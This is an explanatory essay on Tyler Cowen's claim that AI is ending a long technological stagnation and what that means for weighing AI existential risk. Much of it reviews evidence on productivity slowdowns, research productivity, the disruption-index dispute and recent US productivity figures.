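# Technological stagnation, its possible end, and the baseline for judging existential risk from AI

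## What does technological stagnation have to do with the risk from AI?

In March 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published an essay linking technological stagnation to existential risk. Technological stagnation is a long period in which radical new technologies arrive slowly. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Cowen argued that people alive today have known almost no radical technological change. He argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is ending this period of stability, so nobody should judge the dangers of AI as if the stability would otherwise continue.

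Cowen posted the essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution about four months after ChatGPT was released. A few weeks later The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted it with light edits. Its editor, Bari Weiss, wrote an introduction and took the lesson to be that nobody can or will stop this technology. Her introduction appeared the same week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind AI, left Google and said that developers should not scale the systems up further until they understood whether they could control them.

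### The terms

Existential risk covers more than extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count, even if everyone survived it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, provided that civilisation recovered. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that of human extinction. They think such risks are more likely to come from future systems that are more capable and more general than those of their own day.

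Stagnation is harder to pin down. Nobody keeps an agreed count of radical inventions, so economists usually infer the pace of technology from productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff put in ten hours between them and turn out 200 loaves, their labour productivity is 20 loaves an hour. That number can rise simply because the owner buys a second oven, which is more capital and no new idea. To take out the effect of the oven, economists compute total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The usual calculation weights the growth of each input by the share of income that it earns, and subtracts:

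TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours worked)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that output and capital each grow by 3% a year, hours grow by 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. TFP growth is then 3 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.4%. Labour productivity grows by about 2% (3 minus 1), of which 0.6 points come from extra capital per hour and 1.4 from TFP. Because TFP is a leftover, it measures technical progress only roughly. Better management also raises it, and errors in counting the inputs can too.

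Cowen's essay contains no productivity figures. It describes stagnation in lived experience, meaning how little people's working lives and surroundings change. These could change a great deal while measured productivity grows slowly, and Cowen seems to expect that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a speech in which Cowen told his audience that virtually all of them would end up in jobs radically different from the ones they had expected. In the same speech he forecast that AI would lift economic growth only from 2% to 2.5%, because government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which he put at 40% to 50% of American GDP, would adjust very slowly. Someone could therefore agree with Cowen that this stagnation is over and still see fairly little change in the growth statistics.

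### Cowen's argument, step by step

The essay starts from two features of the world Cowen has lived in all his life: American hegemony over much of the globe, with relative physical safety for Americans, and an absence of truly radical technological change. He says this of "most Americans at least", exempting people old enough to remember the Second World War and conscripts sent to Korea or Vietnam. Everyone else, he says, has been living in a bubble "outside of history". In the 2026 speech, as Lichtenberg reports it, Cowen contrasted this with the experience of his grandmother, born in 1905, who saw cars, aeroplanes, radio and television arrive in her first fifty years.

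Cowen argues that AI ends the technological half of this calm. He says biomedicine might as well, and he leaves open whether Ukraine and Taiwan will end the political half. He expects "moving" history to follow, in which people's fortunes rise and fall in ways almost nobody has prepared for. His main model is the printing press, which enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and Mao's Red Book. He also connects it to the Wars of Religion. Still, he thinks anyone redoing world history would choose to have the press without hesitating. He expects AI, too, to do a large absolute amount of harm and considerably more good.

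Cowen holds that people can foresee only the short-term effects of a radical technology, and those imperfectly. Nobody at the start of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of what it would bring. He applies this to everyone, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those who expect AI to destroy humanity. So when someone assigns a high existential risk to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human intelligence across the board), Cowen declines to argue on that person's terms. His own position is "radical agnosticism". He considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely, and extinction one distant possibility among many.

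Cowen also explains how he thinks people talk themselves into pessimism. Destroying is easier than creating, and a story of destruction is easier to tell than a story of how a complicated society holds together. He argues that people who reason about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they reason, whatever the facts are. He is especially scornful of nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, an internet forum where people had been discussing AI risk for years. He still supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

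Cowen's central argument is that the current stasis will end anyway, probably soon, so people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they build AI. This is his reply to the objection that such uncertainty is a reason to stop, just as nobody would board an aeroplane with no idea whether it could land. He therefore replaces the question of whether to go ahead with the question of whether the world will at least gain something from leaving the stasis.

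He answers that with AI, it does. Intelligence becomes more freely available, and some of it can go towards reducing other existential risks. American hegemony may last a little longer, because American firms lead. He argues that waiting would leave the alignment problem to China, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement in a world that cannot make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He also argues that a civilisation without the confidence to face more intelligence may be in danger of perishing with or without AI. He concludes that society should go ahead with AI, and that it already has. Three years later, Cowen repeated the point about rivals in the subtitle of Cowen (2026), *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, where he grants that governments are tempted to slow AI down but adds that America's enemies will not do so.

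### Three meanings of "baseline"

Cowen's reframing changes the baseline that people compare AI risk with. The word "baseline" has three meanings in this debate, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

A historical base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. A car insurer uses one when it prices a nineteen-year-old's policy by looking at the claims of other nineteen-year-olds. The rate depends on which cases count as similar. Cowen compares AI to fire, the printing press and fossil fuels, all of which humanity survived. Someone who thinks AI resembles a new and more capable species will look at the extinction of the Neanderthals and get a much higher rate of disaster.

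The counterfactual baseline is what would happen, risks included, if the AI advance did not take place. A patient deciding on an operation with a 2% death rate should make the same kind of comparison, weighing that rate against the death rate of the untreated disease. Cowen's claim that stasis is not on offer means that people have been comparing AI with a world that stays as it is, which is like comparing the operation with perfect health.

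Another baseline is the testing baseline, the tools and knowledge against which a safety test measures what a model adds. When AI developers test whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon, they must decide what tools and knowledge people would have without it. The weaker those tools are, the more useful the model will look. The result can affect how a company develops and releases the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe harms, requires it to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

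One number can look very different against each of these. Take a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over twenty years. Had humanity run that risk in every twenty-year period for the past two thousand years, its chance of getting through would have been about 0.6% (0.95 multiplied by itself a hundred times), so by the standard of history 5% is enormous. But suppose that a world without advanced AI would run a 4% risk over the same twenty years, from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that AI would remove all of it while bringing its own 5%. Building AI would then add a single percentage point. And a test of one particular chatbot might find no added danger whatever, because everything it can tell a would-be poisoner is already in the library. That finding would be quite compatible with the 5%, which concerns where the whole technology is going. (The 4% is invented for the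 arithmetic. What the real figure might be is a large part of the dispute.)

Most estimates of existential risk from AI come without a baseline. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) collects several in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*. Altman once put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has repeatedly said 25%, and once 10%, but his figure also covers futures that go very badly without extinction, so it isn't directly comparable to Altman's. In a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers, about a third put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more.

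Smith compares all this to a door-to-door salesman offering a superior microwave oven that has a 2 to 25 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. The joke works because of the counterfactual baseline it assumes, in which the householder can refuse and keep using an ordinary microwave that harms nobody. Cowen denies that anyone has a harmless status quo to return to. Smith is aware of this difficulty, and says that one reason for building such a thing is the belief that someone else will otherwise build it.

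### Two claims that can come apart

The essay's five steps combine two claims. The first is empirical, that a long technological stagnation is ending. The second is about judgement, that people should therefore stop weighing AI against continued calm and, once they do, should go ahead with AI. Cowen connects the two so smoothly that they can look like one claim, but several people have accepted only one of them.

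The clearest case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who had debated Cowen in person. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he grants that AI will be transformative and that the bubble outside history may be ending. He also agrees that the good will probably outweigh the bad, that America must stay ahead of China, and even that the world is going ahead with AI. But he rejects Cowen's judgement of the danger. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next twenty years, which he calls "scary high". He sees the end of the bubble as a reason for alarm, because if AGI amounts to a hundred million of the world's best researchers, it can speed up the design of a bioweapon as readily as the design of a medicine, and engineers do not yet know how to control it reliably. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, two bloggers who follow AI closely, also wrote replies.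 According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that they neither used historical analysis nor addressed the argument about China.

A more personal version of the same split appears in *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), an essay by a programmer born in 1994. It describes growing up in the great stagnation and reading books about molecular machines and interstellar travel, while the actual near future held thinner screens and cheaper solar panels. AI was the first thing that made the imagined future feel close. By September 2026 the writer still believed in the stagnation and wanted it to end, but had become extremely concerned about AI. This was because people without economic value would lose their political power, developers' ability to make the systems more capable was outrunning their ability to control or understand them, and humans seemed ready to hand over control voluntarily.

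This combination may be fairly common among people who worry about AI. Cowen had been asking such people for forecasts that an investor could act on. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he had received from them was mostly bullish, such as to buy Nvidia, which makes AI chips. That advice makes sense coming from people who expect AI to grow very fast, whatever they think will happen afterwards.

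A reader could also reject Cowen's history but accept the claim about comparison. The day after the essay appeared, Smith (2023) called it very good on Twitter but strongly disagreed with one of its basic premises. In his view, the world had already been living through truly radical technological change for more than a decade. If he is right, there was no recent calm for AI to end, and the first step of Cowen's history is wrong. But a country that rejected AI would still face nuclear weapons and laboratories able to engineer a virus, and it would have to count those dangers in its baseline whether or not the previous fifty years had been stagnant.

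## Was there a technological stagnation?

Smith was objecting to a case that Cowen had been making since 2011, when he published a short book called *The Great Stagnation*. The book argued that the American economy had grown fast for so long because it had low-hanging fruit: free land, bright children who had not yet been sent to school, and the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By about 1973 Americans had used up most of it, and the typical family's income, after decades of steep growth, began to rise only slowly. Cowen thought the internet gave people a lot of enjoyment but few jobs and little revenue. Otherwise, he thought, material life was not so different from what it had been in 1953, with the same cars, refrigerators and light switches.

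Cowen also expected the stagnation to end. *Draft for comment*, an essay arguing that ideas can become harder to find without causing stagnation, notes that he predicted in the book's subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better". So when he wrote in 2023 that AI was ending the calm, he was identifying the cause of a recovery he had forecast twelve years earlier.

### The productivity slowdown

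Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was more pessimistic and brought far more data. His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* follows American living standards from 1870, and *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016) summarizes it in a few pages. He argues that some inventions matter much more than others, and that the most important ones, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, arrived in a cluster in the late nineteenth century. Over the next hundred years they changed nearly everything about daily life, and American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72. Since 1970, in Gordon's account, progress has been dazzling in entertainment, communication and information processing, but slow in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions.

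Output per hour grew by 1.50% a year in 1890–1920, 2.82% in 1920–70 and 1.62% in 1970–2014. Rising education and extra capital added roughly the same amount in each period, so Gordon attributes all of the mid-century advantage to TFP. A 2016 press article about the book, reposted on the blog Daily Quiddity, breaks his TFP figures down further:

| Period | US TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 1.89 |
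| 1970–94 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–14 | 0.40 |

At 1.89% a year, technical progress alone takes 37 years to double what the same labour and capital can produce, compared with about 174 years at 0.4%. Progress was temporarily faster in the decade after 1994, as firms replaced paper, filing cabinets and card catalogues with computers and the internet, which Gordon thinks they could do only once. According to a reviewer in Prospect, his basic explanation for the whole pattern is that a society can make such changes only once, whether bringing indoor plumbing to its homes or nearly eliminating child mortality.

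A reviewer in The New York Review of Books built an alternative data series in which productivity growth rises more smoothly towards its mid-century peak. Growth in that series still fell from 1.7% a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0% in 1970–2014. The evidence for a slowdown therefore looks solid, a little more so than the evidence that 1920–70 was unique.

Gordon is often taken to be announcing the end of innovation, and he denies it. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040, which isn't far below the 1.38% that the economy had averaged since 1970 outside the 1994–2004 boom. In Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, he notes that the patent office was issuing more and more patents while productivity grew more slowly than in any earlier decade on record. (The figures since 2020 are an early test of his forecast.)

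All this is good evidence that technology has been raising output more slowly, but much weaker evidence about when radical technology arrives. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew by 1.50% a year in 1890–1920, when Americans got electric light, cars, aeroplanes and the first radio broadcasts. It grew by 1.62% a year in 1970–2014, the period of supposed stagnation. Judged by productivity growth alone, the earlier period would seem the less inventive. The gains from its inventions came later, after factories had rewired and cities had paved their roads. Productivity growth therefore tracks the spread of technology through the economy, often decades after the invention. It may also not reflect a technology's importance if that lies mainly outside production, as with the hydrogen bomb, which changed what a war could do to humanity.

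Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, makes Gordon's distinction between information and everything else more bluntly. Progress has been fast in what he calls the world of bits, but he thinks it has nearly stopped in the world of atoms. In 2011 his venture firm complained that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, the maximum length of a Twitter post at the time. One of his examples is travel, where top speeds rose for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, and then fell when Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

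Industry data fit the contrast quite well. According to a Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown, the industries that produce information technology made up only 2.5% of American output over the postwar period, yet they account for the bulk of TFP growth since the 1970s. Measurement may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because statisticians count a faster computer at the same price as more output, and it is much harder to make a similar adjustment for a better medical treatment. But if Thiel is even roughly right, AI came out of computing, the one part of the economy where progress had stayed fast.

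### More researchers for the same progress

The slowdown did not happen because people stopped doing research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a given rate. Their central quantity is research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate of ideas ÷ effective number of researchers

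The growth rate of ideas is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever the research aims to improve, such as crop yields, the density of computer chips or, for a whole economy, TFP. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so spending on equipment raises it just as spending on salaries does.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, roughly 35% a year compounded continuously, held fairly steady for decades, but the effective number of researchers needed to sustain it rose more than eighteenfold from the early 1970s. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If that number is set at 1 at the start, productivity fell from 35 to 35 ÷ 18, or a little under 2. Over four decades or so, that is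 a fall of nearly 7% a year, which means each researcher's contribution halved about every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. They estimated that it halves about every thirteen years in the American economy as a whole. The economist Matt Clancy presents complementary evidence from other papers in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, and the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied the method outside the United States and also found research productivity falling.

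As Nintil stresses, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures how much research progress requires, which is a different question from whether progress has slowed. Chips improved more than a millionfold over the period in which their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, and that is hardly stagnation. The measured fall also depends on counting progress in percentages. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while a doubling today adds tens of billions. If progress were counted as transistors added per researcher, research productivity would have soared.

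Percentages are still a sensible choice, because some standard growth models predict that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues tested that prediction and found that it fails badly. If each researcher contributes less every year, growth holds steady only while research effort keeps multiplying, and it fades once new researchers, or the money to pay them, run short. The finding gives a reason why stagnation could happen, but it doesn't establish that it did.

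### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Productivity and research spending are both indirect measures of technological progress. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the character of new knowledge itself, using 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents. Their paper, published in *Nature*, was soon commonly cited as evidence of stagnation.

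Their measure, the CD index, rests on a simple intuition. If a paper overturns its field, later authors cite it and stop citing the work that came before. If it builds on its field, later authors cite both. For each paper, count the works published in the following five years and sort them:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
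- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 (purely consolidating) to 1 (purely disruptive). Suppose 60 later works cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references, and 20 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA made rival models obsolete and scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating electronic structure also contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it built on established theorems and scores −0.22.

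Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications.

Park, Leahey and Funk also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the amount of consolidating work grew. By this measure, radical discoveries did not become less frequent, but producing them took a much larger scientific workforce, much as Bloom and colleagues would predict. The timing also fits poorly with a stagnation, because disruptiveness fell fastest in the early part of the data. For papers, that means the decades after 1945, when TFP grew at its fastest rate ever by Gordon's account.

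### The dispute over missing references

The dispute over this measurement began with a preprint from a group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and KU Leuven, with one member also at Harvard. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) pointed out that when a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are automatically zero. As soon as one later work cites the paper, its score is F ÷ F = 1, the same as that of a maximally disruptive paper.

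Such entries were common in old records and became rarer as databases improved, which by itself would pull the average down. A bug in the plotting software also left every score of exactly 1, including those of 972,161 papers, out of the original study's charts of the distribution, though the averages still counted them. When Holst and colleagues excluded those works, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They then checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents.

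In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to their critics by analysing the dataset that Holst and colleagues preferred. After leaving out every work without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' regression, which marks works without references so that these cannot drive the trend, to the data from their own original study. For papers, they found a highly statistically significant fall of 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

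Park and colleagues were scathing about the dataset their critics used. It holds nearly three times as many zero-reference works as their own, and they traced the excess to millions of editorials, obituaries, letters and books that nobody would expect to cite anything. The works classed as scientific papers included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Park and colleagues also looked up the critics' 100 hand-checked papers in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original study, and found 48, of which 45 had their references properly recorded.

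*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had softened their title. The preprint called dataset artefacts the hidden drivers of the decline, while the version VUB (2026) cites says they "can partially drive" it. In another announcement, VUB goes further than the published title and says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction.

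The reply does seem to show that the trend is still downward, but it gives less support for the original size of the decline. A fall of 0.082 is much smaller than the drops of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original charts, although the comparison is loose because the regression also adjusts for other things. The Nobel benchmark is not very reassuring either. If prize-winning papers average only 0.13 on a scale that goes up to 1, the index separates great discoveries from ordinary work rather weakly.

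Most other evidence also suggests a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline. The review is not neutral, since Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors and the search started from papers that cite theirs or closely related ones. But several of the studies don't use citation data. One used the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints.

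Wu and colleagues take this breadth as a sign that the decline is real. They may well be right, but the woodblock prints suggest a less dramatic reading, in which almost any body of work becomes less disruptive as it accumulates and later works have more predecessors to resemble. The decline would then reflect maturing fields, and societies can start new ones. The exceptions in the inventory fit this reading. Disruptiveness rose in AI research after 2014, and highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980. The evidence on AI is mixed, though, since another study in the inventory finds that AI patents have become less disruptive over the past two decades.

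*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that the index measures citation habits rather than changes of paradigm. The index sorts papers by how later authors cite them, without anyone examining their contents. The objection seems too strong for well-studied cases such as DNA, but it is a fair worry about an average over millions of papers, across six decades in which citation habits changed a great deal.

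### A century and a half at 2%

The simplest argument against stagnation is that American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In a February 2026 talk, Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the four people behind the study of research productivity, plotted average income per person since the late nineteenth century. On the plot's ratio scale, where equal percentage changes cover equal distances, the data stay close to a straight 2% line throughout. Electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived without any lasting change in the growth rate.

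Gordon accepts this number. In Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, he gives average growth in output per person as 2.0% a year from 1891 to 2007. His figures by period explain how he can see a rise and fall where Jones sees a line:

| % a year | 1920–70 | 1970–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Hours worked per person | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
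| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

Before 1970, Americans used part of their productivity gains to work shorter hours. After 1970, women entered paid work in large numbers and average hours per person stopped falling. This offset about a third of the slowdown in output per hour, so growth in output per person fell by 0.7 percentage points. A drop that size is easy to miss on a chart covering 150 years, but if output per person had kept growing at 2.46% after 1970, it would have been about 28% higher by 2006.

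The last column looks like a real break, but those ten years include the financial crisis and the start of the baby boomers' retirement. In 2026, Jones still called the long-run rate stable. Whether the slowdown after 1970 counts as a stagnation therefore depends partly on the period it is compared with. Growth was much slower than in the decades before it, but not far from the average of the whole industrial era.

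The steady line is also compatible with ideas getting harder to find. Rearranging the definition that Bloom and colleagues use gives

growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

A hypothetical economy with 100 researchers, each adding 0.02 percentage points to annual growth, grows at 2% a year. Some decades later it has 1,800 researchers, each adding about 0.0011 points, and it still grows at 2%. These figures support both the view that there was no stagnation, because growth held steady, and the view that the economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

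Jones also raises the possibility that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. Without computers, growth after 1970 might have dropped to 1% instead of staying near 2%. In that case, even a radical new technology could leave the growth rate unchanged, because it would only be offsetting the declining contribution of older ones. We therefore cannot infer from constant growth whether the inventions behind it were many and modest or few and radical.

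### Do the statistics miss the digital economy?

Another reply to the stagnationists is that progress continued but statisticians failed to measure it. GDP counts what people pay for, so when a free map on a phone replaces a paper atlas and a satellite navigation unit, measured output may fall even though people are better off.

This certainly happens. But it can explain a *slowdown* only if statisticians started missing more than they used to. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested that idea in a 2017 article on the weak productivity growth after 2004. He calculated that if growth had continued at its earlier pace, the American economy would have produced roughly $3 trillion more in 2015. He then checked in four ways whether uncounted digital benefits could plausibly account for the gap.

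If the missing output were digital, productivity should have slowed most in the countries that make or use the most information technology. It slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much of the technology they made or used. He also collected other economists' estimates of what internet services are worth to users beyond what they pay, and these fell far short of $3 trillion. He calculated that to account for even a modest share of the gap, the digital industries would have had to grow several times as fast as measured. Finally, if firms pay workers to make things that they give away, national income should exceed measured national output. It did, but the difference had opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits, with no sign of extra wages.

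Syverson's tests make it hard to attribute the post-2004 slowdown to the uncounted benefits of free apps, but they don't address the larger slowdown after 1970. The best evidence on that is Gordon's argument that the statistics missed more before 1970 than after. They counted clean running water, waste disposal and indoor bathrooms only at what people paid for them, and left out the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950. Gordon reports that when the economic historian Nick Crafts included the value of declining mortality in 1900–50, growth in output per person roughly tripled. Better accounting might therefore make the slowdown after 1970 look larger. That could change if someone showed that people value their phones as much as earlier generations valued the fall in child deaths, but this seems hard to show.

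### Were phones and the internet radical?

Smith and Zvi Mowshowitz can accept all these figures and still reject Cowen's premise. In a 2023 reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz wrote that his life began with rotary phones, no internet and almost no computers, and that he and most people he knew now spent their days using modern phones, the internet and computers. He doubted that much of human history had seen faster technological change than the last fifty years. The radical change that Smith sees began when TFP growth, as measured by Gordon, was weakest.

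Their argument appeals to how people spend their time, and by that standard it is strong. But it relies heavily on "most people he knew", and a blogger and a hospital cleaner could honestly give opposite answers about whether technology had transformed their working day. Gordon cites the economic historian Greg Clark, who observed that services make up 80% of the American economy and that many service jobs, such as cooking, serving food and cleaning, are as old as towns. Clark imagined that workers brought from the fourteenth century could do many of these jobs with very little training.

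Cowen's description of an "absence of truly radical technological change" is therefore stronger than the evidence. The evidence supports a slowdown after 1970 in how fast technology raised output, with most of the remaining progress in one part of the economy. That is probably enough to support his claim that few living Americans have experienced an upheaval on the scale of electrification. But it doesn't show that the past fifty years brought little technological change that matters for risk, because the same advances in computing that barely raised measured productivity also made AI possible.

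## Do the productivity figures show that it is ending?

Since 2019 American productivity has grown considerably faster than the 1.20% a year that Gordon forecast. In a preliminary estimate published on 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector at 3.6% for the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up only 0.1% (ANI, 2026). These rates are annualised, so they show the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the last quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

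The weak growth that followed 2007 therefore seems to be over, or at least interrupted. But the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average growth since 1947 at 2.1% a year. Growth in the 2020s has been ordinary by post-war standards, and looks good mainly in comparison with the poor 2010s.

They also fall short of the 2.82% a year that Gordon found for 1920–70, and the gap is probably larger than it looks. Gordon's series covers the whole economy, while the nonfarm business figures leave out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, which together make up about a quarter of GDP. Cowen expects government and nonprofits to be among the slowest sectors to adjust to AI. If he is right, the headline figure will overstate productivity growth in the whole economy.

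Manufacturing has contributed little to the recovery, so Thiel's complaint about the world of atoms still applies. Manufacturing productivity grew by 0.5% a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, up from 0.1% in 2007–2019 but far below the average of 2.1% since 1987. The bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so these figures can't be compared directly with the nonfarm ones.

### A single quarter is weak evidence

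Productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 2.8% that economists in a Reuters poll had expected, according to Mutikani in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. That figure may not hold, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its estimates as better data on output and hours come in, and the previous year's revisions were large. The bureau published its first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 in January 2026 and for the fourth quarter in March. The table compares first estimates with later ones, all in annualised percentages.

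| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 | Growth in hours cut from 0.5 to 0.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Growth in output cut from 2.6 to 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Growth in output raised |

These changes are large partly because the rates are annualised. A rate of 3.6% a year means that output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. If the bureau later finds that it overstated the quarter's output by 0.3%, the annualised rate drops by 1.2 points, which is roughly what happened to the figure for the last quarter of 2025.

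Even a perfectly measured quarter would be weak evidence of a trend, because productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. In the September data, the rates for the four quarters of 2025 were −0.9%, 4.2%, 5.2% and 1.6%.

Comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier are steadier, though revisions affect them too. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, a summary of the January release, reports growth of 1.9% over the year to the third quarter of 2025. By September 2026 the bureau had revised this to 2.5%. Averages over several years are the safest guide. The estimate of annual growth since late 2019 rose from 2.0% in January 2026 to 2.1% in September and 2.2% in November, partly because the later estimates include more quarters.

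### The J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies the effects of digital technology, thinks the gains from AI have begun to show. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He based this estimate on a large downward revision to job growth while output appeared to be growing strongly.

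His interpretation rests on the productivity J-curve, which he set out in 2021 with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who had tested whether free digital services explained the earlier slowdown. A new general-purpose technology is of limited use until firms have reorganised around it by redesigning procedures, retraining staff and putting their records in order. This work is an investment because it pays off for years, but the statistics count very little of it as output.

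Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle 10 claims a day. It buys an AI system and takes 10 people off claims to redesign the process. The other 90 settle 900 claims, so measured productivity falls from 10 claims per employee to 9, even though everyone is working just as hard and the firm is building something valuable. Two years later the new process is ready, and all 100 employees settle 12 claims a day each. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but this overstates the progress because some of the rise is the return on two years of work that nobody counted as investment. A graph of measured productivity would dip and then climb above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

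Brynjolfsson believes that the American economy is moving from the dip to the climb, but official figures for productivity growth in 2025 are lower than his estimate. In March 2026 the bureau put growth for 2025 at 2.2%, according to CME Group's notes on the release, and by September the figure was 2.1%. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5%, which is closer to his estimate but still below it. Productivity also grew faster in 2024, by 3.0%, which counts against a take-off in 2025.

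A larger difficulty is that the J-curve can fit almost any productivity figure. Slow growth can mean that firms are still investing, and fast growth that they have started to benefit. The theory does predict that firms that began reorganising early should pull ahead of otherwise similar firms that did not, but testing this requires data on individual firms rather than national averages.

### Where the bet with Gordon stands

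Brynjolfsson has also made a public bet with Gordon that productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, and he is well ahead.

Ten years of growth at 1.8% would leave output per hour 19.5% above its starting level (1.018 multiplied by itself ten times is 1.195). At 2.2% a year for the six and three-quarter years to the third quarter of 2026, it has already risen by about 15.8%. That leaves a further 3.2% to come in three and a quarter years:

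1.195 ÷ 1.158 ≈ 1.032, or just under 1% a year

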